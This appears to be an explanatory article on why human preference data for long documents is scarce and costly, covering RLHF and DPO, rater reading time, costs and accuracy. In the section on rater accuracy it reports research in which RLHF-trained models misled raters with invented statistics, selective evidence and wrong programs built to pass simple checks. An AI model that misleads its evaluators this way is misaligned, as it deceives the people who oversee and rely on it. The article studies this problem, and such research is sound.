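# Human preference data for long documents: why it is scarce and what is used in its place

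## What is preference data, and what changes when the document is long?

Preference data consists of prompts, each paired with two answers from a language model and a label that marks the better one. Developers use this data late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to make its answers more useful and more pleasant to read. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

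The person who chooses is a rater, also called a "labeler" or "annotator" in many papers, who is paid to judge model answers. One prompt with its two answers and its label is a preference pair. Developers also pay people to write ideal answers, but Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Collections of preference pairs can therefore grow large. For example, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) contains 1.3 million human choices, each between two long answers to the same question.

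Preference data depends on the rater being able to tell which answer is better. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a 60-page supply contract for the buyer's management. The contract is about 30,000 words, or 40,000 tokens (the units in which models read text, each about three quarters of an English word). Summary A is clear and well organised, but it leaves out clause 41, which allows the supplier to end the contract on thirty days' notice. Summary B is stiff and a little repetitive, but it reports clause 41. B is the better summary for a buyer who depends on those supplies, but a rater who has not read the contract will probably choose A.

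### From a choice to a score

Raters often mark their choice on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to A or B before training. The label also only compares the two answers with each other, so both may be wrong.

The next step in RLHF is to train a reward model on the pairs. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

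P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

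Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces a loss equal to −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where the logarithm is natural. Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 2.0 and summary B at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a predicted chance of about 0.82 that a rater picks A. The loss is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks B, in which case training moves the two scores towards each other.

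Suppose ten raters judge this pair. The three who read the contract choose B, and the seven who didn't read it choose A. Fitted to this pair alone, the Bradley-Terry model scores A above B by log(7/3), or about 0.85. The model treats the disagreement as random variation around a real difference in quality, but the seven raters all made their mistake for the same reason. Hiring seventy more raters who work the same way would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

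In the last step of RLHF, the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as RLHF: the highest average score, minus a number β times the drift from the starting model. This problem has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and divides by a constant Z(x) so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

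r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

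The symbols are as follows:

- x is the prompt, which in the example means the request and all 60 pages of the contract.
- y_w is the answer the rater chose (w for "winning") and y_l the one the rater rejected (l for "losing").
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model.
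- β sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.

The full loss is the average of L over all pairs.

Suppose the rater chose summary A. Before training, the model and its frozen copy assign the same probabilities, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Some steps later, the model gives A four times its original probability and B half of its. *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) set β to 0.15 for training on long documents. With that value, the term inside σ is 0.15 × (log 4 − log 0.5), or 0.312, and the loss has fallen to 0.549. Measured by the loss, the training is working, but the model has also become more likely to produce A, the summary without clause 41.

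Wrong labels can carry extra weight here. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO makes larger updates the more the model's current ranking of a pair disagrees with the label. If a model has already learned from good labels to favour B by 1.5 points on the scale of β-weighted log ratios, a correct label on this pair gets a weight of only 0.18, because there is little left to learn. A wrong label gets 0.82, more than four times as much.

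In both methods, the prompt x includes the document, in this case the contract, and each label is treated as a judgement of the answer given that contract. A rater who skips the contract judges the answer alone, but the resulting label looks the same in the data file.

### What a rater has to read

"Long" covers several situations, and the reading differs in each.

When the input is long and the answers are short, the rater can read the answers in seconds and spends the time on the document. How much of the document the rater has to read depends on the question. For "May the supplier end the contract early?", the rater might need only to read clause 41 and check that no later amendment changes it. If one of the answers is "No, the supplier has no such right", a rater who has not yet found the clause has to keep reading until they find it or reach the last page. Judging a summary requires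 reading the whole document, which for a novel takes a day or more. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the hired raters took over 12 hours on average to read one book.

When the output is the long part, the prompt may be a single line, such as a request for a report on battery recycling, while each answer runs to twenty pages. The rater has to read forty pages to compare two answers, even before checking anything. To check the facts, the rater also has to open the sources that the reports cite, and the two reports may cite different ones. Completeness is also harder to judge because there is no given document to compare against, so the rater needs to know the subject well enough to notice what a report leaves out.

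The third situation is a long record of work. An agent, a language model that does a task through a series of actions, may read dozens of files in a codebase, edit some of them, run tests and edit again. To compare two such attempts, a rater needs the original request, both sets of changes, the surrounding code they affect, and often the log of what each agent tried. The agent's final message describing its work is the easiest part to read but the least reliable basis for choosing between the attempts.

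Preference learning has long been applied to records of behaviour. Lambert recounts that its early uses were often control problems. *RENEW* (2026), which applies the method to learned simulators, describes the usual setup. A rater compares two segments of an agent's behaviour and marks one as better or calls a tie, and the Bradley-Terry formula is fitted to segments instead of answers. This works when a rater can judge a segment from its contents alone, which is often not possible in software. For example, an agent can neatly rename a function in one file, for a good reason, and break a payment module that no one opens until the end of the month.

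### Judging with and without the document

A rater can judge the fluency, tone and organisation of summary A from its text alone. To judge faithfulness and completeness, the rater also needs the contract. An answer is faithful if the document supports what it says, and complete if it covers everything in the document that matters to the question.

Researchers working on different tasks have made nearly the same distinction between qualities that can be judged without the document and qualities that must be checked against it. Wu and colleagues told their raters to judge coherence "ignoring the passage", but to judge accuracy and coverage against it. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) made the same division for summaries of novels, and observed that earlier work on book-length text had kept to coherence because the books were too long to check. LongReward, which uses a language model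 as the judge, scores helpfulness and logical consistency from the question and answer alone, and uses the document only to score faithfulness and completeness. *LongCrafter* (2026) still evaluates answers on those four qualities. Reward models built for ordinary prompts didn't need the distinction, but *LongRM* (2025) had to add faithfulness to the usual criteria, such as helpfulness and safety, when it extended reward models to long inputs.

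Faithfulness is easier to check than completeness, because the rater can search the document for each claim in the answer. If summary A includes the claim that the buyer must pay within 45 days, the rater can find the payment clause, read a paragraph and decide. LongReward checks faithfulness this way. For each statement, it retrieves the five most relevant passages of 128 tokens, a total of 640 tokens, which is under 2% of the example contract. Checking completeness means looking for points the answer left out, so there is no claim to search for. LongReward therefore goes through the whole document in pieces of 4,096 tokens and notes what is relevant to the question. For the 40,000-token contract, that means reading ten pieces.

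Even faithfulness can't always be checked by looking up a single passage. Kim and colleagues analysed 205 unfaithful claims from book summaries and found that about half required indirect reasoning to refute. No sentence in the book contradicted these claims outright, so the reader had to put several passages together. The same problem arises in contracts, where the claim "The supplier must deliver until 2030" may match clause 7 word for word and still be wrong because of clause 41.

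A rater can't find an omission by reading only the summary. Nothing in summary A is false or unclear, and no sentence in it would prompt a careful reader to check clause 41. To find the gap, the rater has to know what the contract contains and decide which parts matter, since every summary leaves out most of its source. Wu and colleagues told raters to penalise a summary for missing important information and for including trivial detail, and to judge each summary by how well it used its length. The importance of a detail may also depend on distant parts of the text. Wu and colleagues give the example of mystery novels, where an early detail turns out to matter only at the end. Similarly, a thirty-day notice period seems minor until the reader reaches the schedule showing that a replacement supplier needs six months.

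The book summaries in *FABLES* show that a summary can be mostly faithful and still incomplete. The raters had already read the novels for pleasure, so they could notice gaps. They rated about 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus, the best of five models from that period, as faithful, yet their comments mentioned omissions in 52% of its summaries and 85% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The faithfulness and omission percentages can't be compared directly, because faithfulness was counted per claim and omissions per summary. The omission figures are probably too low, since the raters wrote free comments and did not try to list every gap.

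Language models have a similar difficulty. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can tell what someone has removed from a text. They did poorly, and did worse when fewer pieces were missing. A summary that omits a single clause is close to that harder case. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, reports that models on that benchmark, given the original and edited texts side by side, caught insertions with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 86% to 99.5%. Their performance fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. Someone checking a summary can't match it to the source line by line in this way.

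The choice of question can hide omissions. *LongForge* (2026) examined 1,000 samples from each of seven collections of training questions about long documents and found that 82.4% asked for a single piece of information. An answer to such a question either contains the item or does not, and average completeness was high, at 0.913. We can infer little about summaries from that figure, because a summary can include nine important points and miss the tenth.

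Comparing two answers helps the rater somewhat. Summary B mentions a termination right and summary A does not, so an attentive rater can notice the difference and check clause 41 in a few minutes instead of an afternoon. This works only if one of the answers includes the clause. Developers usually draw both answers from the same model or closely related ones, and Kim and colleagues found that all five models they studied frequently left out key events. If both summaries omit clause 41, even a rater who has read every page still has to pick one, and the label carries no information about the clause.

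## How much human time does one judgement on a long document take?

A rater who reads a long document before judging answers about it spends nearly all of the time reading. In Wu and colleagues' work on book summaries, raters took 2.5 minutes to read a passage of about 600 tokens, then 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it or 4 minutes to write one. For a whole book, reading took 12 hours or more, and writing a summary took over an hour.

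Comparing instead of writing saves a much smaller share of a rater's time when the document is long. On the short passage, comparing takes 4 minutes in total and writing takes 6.5. On the book, both jobs start with the same 12 hours of reading, so a rater who only compares saves about one hour in thirteen.

Wu and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by giving raters short passages, or summaries of passages, instead of books. They estimated that the labour spent on 100,000 of these tasks would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. At 13 hours a book, that is 26,000 hours, or about thirteen years of full-time work for one person.

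### Sharing one reading among several comparisons

The obvious saving is to ask for several comparisons after each reading. If R is the reading time, c the time for each comparison and k the number of comparisons per reading, then

time per comparison = R/k + c

Wu and colleagues usually collected three comparisons per passage, for which the formula gives 2.5/3 + 1.5, or 2.3 minutes each. Their raters took only 1.8 minutes, probably because the three comparisons usually covered all the pairs among three summaries, so the rater read three summaries instead of six. This overlap also reduces the information the three comparisons can provide, from at most 3 bits to at most log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, because three summaries have only six possible rankings.

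For a 12-hour book, R is 720 minutes. If the time budget is 10 minutes per comparison and c is still 1.5 minutes, 720/k can be at most 8.5 minutes, so the rater must make at least 85 comparisons per reading. The rater would read for 12 hours and compare for about two more. Assuming 1.5 minutes per comparison is optimistic, because book summaries could run to 384 tokens, three times the limit for passage summaries. If each comparison took 4 minutes, the rater would have to make 120.

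Few developers would want 85 comparisons on one book, because the labels would have so much in common. A rater who overlooked clause 41 while reading the supply contract will make the same mistake in every comparison where that clause matters. Survey statisticians meet this problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with the design effect. Applied here, k labels from one reading are worth

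k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent labels. The correlation ρ measures how alike two labels from the same reading tend to be. At ρ = 0, every label counts in full, and at ρ = 1, all of them together are worth one. Wu and colleagues mention that sharing a reading raises the correlation in the data, but the values of ρ below are illustrations and not measurements. Each row assumes 85 comparisons on a 12-hour book, at 1.5 minutes each.

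| ρ | Independent labels that the 85 are worth | Rater time per independent label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 10 minutes |
| 0.05 | 16.3 | 52 minutes |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 3 hours |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.1 hours |

Adding more comparisons helps little, because the number of independent labels approaches 1/ρ as k grows, and that limit is 5 when ρ is 0.2. Each independent label therefore takes at least a fifth of the reading time, or 144 minutes, however many comparisons the rater makes. The time per independent label is lowest when k is √(R(1 − ρ)/(cρ)), about 44 comparisons here, and is still 2.9 hours.

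The design effect is exact for an average, such as the share of comparisons that one model wins. Training a reward model uses the labels in a more complicated way, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much a reward model would learn from 85 labels on one book.

Asking different questions about the same document should lower the correlation. Wu and colleagues found it hard to get several distinct summaries of one book from the same person. *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) handled this by varying the task. The researchers hired people to read short stories and write five summaries of each, with the stated aim of spreading the reading time across several summaries. The first was an overview, and each of the other four answered a specific question about the story. A developer could do the same with preference pairs by asking twenty questions about one contract and collecting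 one comparison for each. A rater who had missed clause 41 would then probably get only a few of the twenty wrong.

### The price of a 128,000-token input

Many language models in 2024 accepted inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words. Raters who read 600 tokens in 2.5 minutes read 240 tokens, or 180 words, a minute. At that pace, 128,000 tokens take 8.9 hours. The pace is also consistent with taking 12 hours to read a whole book, since a rater would cover about 130,000 words in that time, a plausible length for a long novel.

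For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected practising attorneys' judgements of legal work written by a model. They valued the attorneys' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through Snorkel AI, a data company, and $1,000 an hour for those from partner firms. These rates are estimates of what the time was worth, and many of the attorneys worked for free. One full reading of a 128,000-token input would cost about $1,100 at the lower rate and $8,900 at the higher one. If each reading yields three comparisons, the lower figure falls to about $370 per preference pair.

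Ordinary raters are cheaper, and every $10 of hourly pay adds about $89 to the cost of the reading. But many long documents are contracts, financial reports or technical files, which an ordinary rater may read in full without recognising what matters.

### Experts and their documents

Contracts also take longer per page than novels. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes 510 contracts in which law students marked 41 kinds of clause, such as those on governing law or on transferring the contract to someone else. Each student first trained for 70 to 100 hours and worked from more than 100 pages of rules. Three other people checked each mark.

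Hendrycks and colleagues estimate the value of this work at over $2 million. They assume at least four reviews of each of the 9,283 pages, 5 to 10 minutes per review, and a rate of $500 an hour. That comes to 3,100 to 6,200 hours and $1.5 million to $3.1 million, or about $3,000 to $6,000 for an average 18-page contract. The rate is at the low end of what large American law firms bill clients, and students did most of the marking. The project therefore probably spent much less, and the estimate of hours is more useful for planning.

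At 5 to 10 minutes a page, one pass through the 60-page supply contract would take 5 to 10 hours. At the book raters' pace, it would take 2.8 hours. Part of the difference comes from the task, because looking for 41 kinds of clause is slower than reading. But a rater comparing two summaries for completeness has a similar job, since a summary might leave out any of those clauses.

Experts also take a long time to compare finished pieces of work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to rank work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. The graders saw the original request and up to 17 reference files. One comparison took over an hour on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studies the time AI saves, puts the figure at 109 minutes, against 404 minutes for an expert to do the task from scratch. To evaluate one model, Patwardhan and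 colleagues collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, a total of 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 expert hours or more.

The attorneys in JudgmentBench were much faster. Yang and colleagues value all their time at about $48,500, for 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 scores against a rubric (a checklist of criteria written for the task). Even if every attorney had been on the lower rate, the total would be 388 hours, or under 8 minutes per judgement. Comparing took less than half as long as scoring, so an average comparison can't have taken much more than 5 minutes.

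At the book raters' pace, a person can read about 900 words in five minutes. Some of the legal tasks came with court filings or deposition transcripts, so the attorneys probably read selectively or used one reading for several comparisons. Either could be reasonable for an experienced lawyer, but a developer who buys comparisons at five minutes each still needs to find out what the raters read in that time.

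### How much of the text the rater has to read

A rater has to read at most the whole document, and many questions require far less. In CUAD, the text marked for one kind of clause makes up about 0.25% of a contract on average. For the 60-page example that is 75 words, which a rater could read in under a minute after finding them.

In *Ref-Long*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) timed people on an easy search. They took 24 pieces of essay text, each about 1,000 tokens long, and inserted into each one five sentences about a little penguin counting some number of stars. The task was to list every piece in which the penguin counted a particular number. Two PhD students did 50 of these tasks and took 124 seconds on average. Their answers were exactly right 92% of the time.

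Reading 24,000 tokens at the book raters' pace would take 100 minutes. The students were nearly fifty times faster, so they can't have read the essays. They most likely scanned for the penguin sentences, which all have the same form and look out of place in an essay. There were 120, about one for every second the students spent. The students also noted which numbers appeared in which piece as they went, which would have saved them from going back.

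Few real questions are this easy to search for. A supplier's right to end a contract may appear under "termination", but it may also be in a clause on price changes that never uses the word, so a rater who searches for it and finds nothing still has to read the contract. The time a judgement takes depends on how much text the rater must read to be confident of the answer, including text that turns out to be irrelevant.

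In *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) timed people on more realistic questions. The benchmark has 503 multiple-choice questions about documents with a median length of 54,000 words, and the people answering could search within the files. The table compares some of the tasks, and its third column gives the time a full reading would take at 180 words a minute.

| Task | Median length (words) | Full reading | Median time spent | Correct |
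|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of AI agents playing games | 13,000 | 1.2 hours | 8.3 minutes | 70% |
| Single legal document | 15,000 | 1.4 hours | 13.1 minutes | 53% |
| Past chats between a user and an assistant | 77,000 | 7.1 hours | 6.5 minutes | 89% |
| Order of events in a novel | 96,000 | 8.9 hours | 9.4 minutes | 75% |
| Translation with a vocabulary book | 132,000 | 12.2 hours | 5.4 minutes | 75% |
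| Code repository | 167,000 | 15.5 hours | 6.4 minutes | 44% |

People spent more than twice as long on legal documents as on vocabulary books, and did worse on the legal documents, even though the vocabulary books were nearly nine times as long. The longest documents therefore did not take the most time. The answer to a legal question may depend on several clauses that refer to each other, while a vocabulary book is made for looking things up.

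The rules of the test narrowed the range of times. People could give up after 15 minutes, and Bai and colleagues sent back for revision any question that a person answered correctly in under 3 minutes. They also acknowledge that some questions might require several hours of reading. Interpreting the times therefore requires the accuracy column. The 6.4 minutes for code repositories is how long people took to choose an answer, and more than half of those answers were wrong.

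The code figure is also a poor guide to how long a code review takes, because a change to the code may affect any number of files, while a multiple-choice question has one answer somewhere in the repository.

### Raters who already know the document

Another way to avoid spending time on reading is to recruit people who have already read the documents. Kim and colleagues did this for the novels in *FABLES*, and Bai and colleagues used the same idea for a wider range of documents.

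The 97 people recruited all had, or were studying for, a degree from a top university, most often in computer science, law or economics. For most tasks, each person uploaded files they had read or used, such as papers, textbooks or novels. The website rejected any file that was under 8,192 words or too similar to earlier uploads. The person then wrote a question with four options, marked the correct one, and pointed to the evidence for it. No one could contribute more than 20 questions.

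Three language models then tried to answer each question, and if all three succeeded, the question went back to its writer as too easy. Otherwise, one of 24 reviewers chosen from the same group tried to answer it with the files open. After choosing an option, the reviewer saw the writer's answer and evidence, and decided whether the answer was objective and correct. A writer could revise a rejected question up to five times. In a final check of 70 questions, Bai and colleagues found 68 entirely correct.

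Writers earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, plus 20 to 50 yuan, depending on length, if the document was over 32,000 words, and another 50 yuan if the question was hard. Reviewers earned 25 yuan per question. The whole collection took more than two months and cost 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or roughly 200 yuan per question.

These payments would be far too low if they had to cover the reading. The documents average 104,000 words, which would take 9.6 hours to read at the book raters' pace. A writer could earn at most 200 yuan per question, or about 21 yuan (around $3) per hour of reading. The method is cheap because the writers had already read the documents for their own reasons.

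The reviewers did not have that advantage. They answered only 53.7% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and gave up on 8%. This result probably understates how well people do on ordinary questions about long documents, because the checks had removed many easy ones. The split by difficulty, 100% on easy questions and 25.1% on hard ones, is even less informative, because a question counted as hard only if the reviewer had failed to solve it within 10 minutes. Still, the reviewers could judge the writer's answer once they saw the evidence, so the writer's reading also saved them time.

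Bai and colleagues collected questions with fixed answers, but the same people could compare two free-form answers about a document they know. R would then fall to the few minutes they need to refresh their memory. However, the supply of such documents is limited, and published texts that many people have read are also likely to be in the training data of language models. When Bai and colleagues withheld the documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still answered 40% of the single-document questions correctly, and they suggest that models may have seen some of the documents in training. A preference pair about such a text may reward an answer that the model produced from memory.

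The people who already know a private document are usually those who work with it. The lawyer who negotiated the supply contract would notice at once that summary A leaves out clause 41. But there may be only one or two such people for each contract, they charge a lawyer's rate, and the contract may be too confidential for a developer to use.

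## How accurate are raters who have not read the whole document?

When no one who knows a document is available, a developer has to rely on raters who have read only part of it. The most useful measurements of their accuracy come from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about texts that take about 20 minutes to read. Researchers have since used the dataset to test whether debates between models help a judge who hasn't read the text.

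### Forty-five seconds with a story

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. The texts average 5,159 tokens, or about 21 minutes of reading at the book raters' pace.

Pang and colleagues wanted questions that a quick skim would not answer. They hired 22 writers, most with a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write ten questions about it. In a timed test, five people per question read the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. In an untimed test, three to five people read the whole text and answered all its questions. Writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each question that most untimed readers judged clear and answered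 as the writer had, but that most people in the timed test got wrong.

The timed group got 48.2% right and the readers 91.2%, where guessing would give 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the timed group knew (0.482 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 31%, of the answers, and the readers knew 88%.

The bonus made these questions harder than ordinary ones, so people who skim probably do better on everyday material. They also improve with practice. The timed group's accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, and Pang and colleagues suggest that its members had learned better ways to search.

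Half of the final questions form a "hard" subset, which most of the timed group got wrong. Readers thought that 26% of the hard questions required at least a third of the text, only slightly more than the 22% of easy ones, although individual readers often disagreed. So for most hard questions, the evidence was in a fairly small part of the text, and people skimming either missed it or didn't recognise it. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the text doesn't help, as it gives the right answer only 26.6% of the time.

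### Three minutes with the text and a model's answer

Raters of model answers usually have more than 45 seconds, but they also read the model's arguments for its conclusion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge such answers before and after RLHF.

For the first of their two tasks, Wen and colleagues took QuALITY questions and kept two options for each, the right one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting. A small language model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the question, the full text and the model's answer, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The 35 raters were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The researchers had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in training, especially those who agreed with whatever the model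 wrote. Raters earned $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each incorrect one.

The other task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program, and could run it and write their own tests. The programs are short, but the task resembles a long-document task because a rater can't tell at a glance how a program will behave on every input.

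Wen and colleagues used three different rewards in training:

- One reward model for the question task learned from 8,525 human judgements of similar arguments, which an earlier study had collected without a time limit.
- Another learned from 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- For programs, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so this was meant to imitate them.

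The human study took 150 hours and covered 250 questions for each task. The table shows how often raters were right overall and how often they accepted a wrong answer (the false positive rate).

| Task and reward | Judgements correct, before RLHF | After | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from similar judgements | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
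| QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, reward from two easy tests | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that false positives rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and in relative terms raters accepted about 60% more wrong answers on both tasks. Each false positive rate comes from roughly 100 questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so its sampling error is about five percentage points.

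The share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 points after training, depending on the reward, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The model's arguments became more consistent and seemed better supported, even when the evidence was invented or one-sided. Its wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that raters tried.

One accuracy figure in the table, 41.5%, is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The scoring may partly explain this. Raters could answer "not sure", which Wen and colleagues counted as rejecting the model's answer, so answering "not sure" when the model was correct counted as an error.

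Lower effort doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the model was trained, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most raters made more errors after the training (71% to 90% of them, depending on the reward).

For preference data on long documents, the figures from before RLHF matter at least as much. Selected raters choosing between two options were correct only 57% to 59% of the time, even with the text on the screen, three minutes per question and a bonus for being right. At the book raters' pace, a person could read 14% of an average QuALITY text in three minutes.

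Pang and colleagues' readers spent hardly more time per question than Wen and colleagues' raters. They took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer its 20 questions, or about three minutes per question, and were 91% correct. This was possible because one reading served all 20 questions, whereas Wen and colleagues assigned questions at random. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Pang and colleagues' readers had four options and no model-written argument for one of them. But a developer with three minutes per judgement would probably get much better labels by having each rater make several judgements about the same document, even though errors on that document would then be correlated.

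### A challenge to the training result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward models scored each argument without seeing the story at all. The language model received only the opening of the story, because the code cut its input to under 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model that can't work out the right answer can only raise its score by arguing more convincingly.

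Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the whole story, used a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, but they did not see the original pattern of the reward rising while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore can't fully explain that pattern, and the older model or the original prompt must have contributed.

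Chandna and colleagues replicated only part of the work and did not repeat the human study or retrain with the other two rewards. On APPS, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that raters found hard to follow. They accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading answers, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

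Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because raters in practice can't check a long text either, and human judges in earlier studies had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions this choice and that those earlier judges had other information to help them.

Because of this criticism, the study can't show what RLHF does under normal conditions. The criticism does not affect the accuracy of the raters before RLHF, who had the full text. Withholding the story from the reward model also makes the experiment more relevant to long documents, because the model is in much the same position as a rater who judges answers about a contract without opening it. How closely a real dataset resembles this case depends on how many of its raters skipped the document.

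A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they rewarded the model only for being correct, its accuracy improved and false positives rose far less than under the flawed rewards.

### What raters read and what they skip

Raters skip text even when there is little of it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced PreferRead, a dataset recording how 300 people read 1,000 preference pairs, with three people judging each pair. All the text was blurred, and raters moved the mouse over it to reveal the words. A word counted as read if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

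De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the source material, and a prompt and its two answers averaged only 356 words. Raters still read just 59% of the words in the prompt and 55% of those in the answers. Some of the gaps mean little, because people pass quickly over words such as "the". But the skipped words were concentrated near the ends of the answers, and raters skipped more of the answer they went on to reject, so many seem to have decided partway through.

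Raters reread something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38%, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected answer in 25%. Of the raters who reread anything, 74% finished with the answer they chose, which suggests that they were confirming a decision they had mostly made. In a long-document task, the document is part of the prompt, so checking an answer against it requires returning to the prompt, which was uncommon here.

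Agreement between raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 means raters agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agree). If raters choose the two answers equally often, this means that two raters agree on about 62% of pairs. Raters who agreed were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed had read more slowly and had more often gone back and forth between the two answers.

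Raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words, almost the same as the 57% covered by those who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of labels. However, they had no independent record of which answer was better, so they could measure agreement but not accuracy. The mouse tracking may also have changed how people read, since some raters in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

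### What raters go by instead

A rater who hasn't checked the source has to choose based on the answer alone. Wen and colleagues cite several earlier studies of what sways such raters. Raters approved flawed answers that sounded assertive (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), answers that flattered the user's views (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), and long answers in a comparison of ChatGPT with the programming site Stack Overflow (Kabir and colleagues, 2023).

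Apparent evidence can also mislead raters. In one case that Wen and colleagues describe, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the rater accepted the answer because of them. Real quotations can mislead too, if the model picks only the ones that support its conclusion.

These cues can be useful, since a confident, well-supported answer may well be better than a vague one, and a rater with two minutes has good reason to use whatever is visible. But raters working under the same conditions will tend to use the same cues, and will then be wrong about the same answers.

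### Random error and shared error

Random errors, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, are equally likely to favour either answer. Suppose that careful raters would choose summary B, the one that reports clause 41, with probability p, and that slips then reverse a fraction ε of the labels. The share of labels for B becomes p′, where

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, the share for B falls from 90% to 74%. B still has the majority, as it does for any ε below one half. Random errors shrink the gap between the scores, and the developer needs more labels to measure it precisely (nearly three times as many here), but the reward model still learns the right order.

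Shared errors, such as those of the raters who missed clause 41, do not average out.

The table uses invented numbers to compare two groups of raters, each correct 62% of the time. In one group, errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. In the other, raters skim. On 70% of pairs, skimming works well enough that each rater is right 80% of the time. On the other 30%, the deciding fact is in a part they don't read and the worse answer sounds better, so each rater is right only 20% of the time.

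| Raters voting on each pair | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 5 | 72% | 68% |
| 25 | 89% | 70% |
| 101 | 99% | 70% |

When raters' errors are independent, the majority vote becomes almost always right as the number of raters grows. When raters skim, the majority can't be right on more than 70% of pairs, because on the other 30% adding raters makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

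Two raters who skim agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), while two with independent errors agree on 53% (0.62² + 0.38²). A developer who used agreement to choose between the groups would therefore pick the skimmers, even though their errors can't be averaged out.

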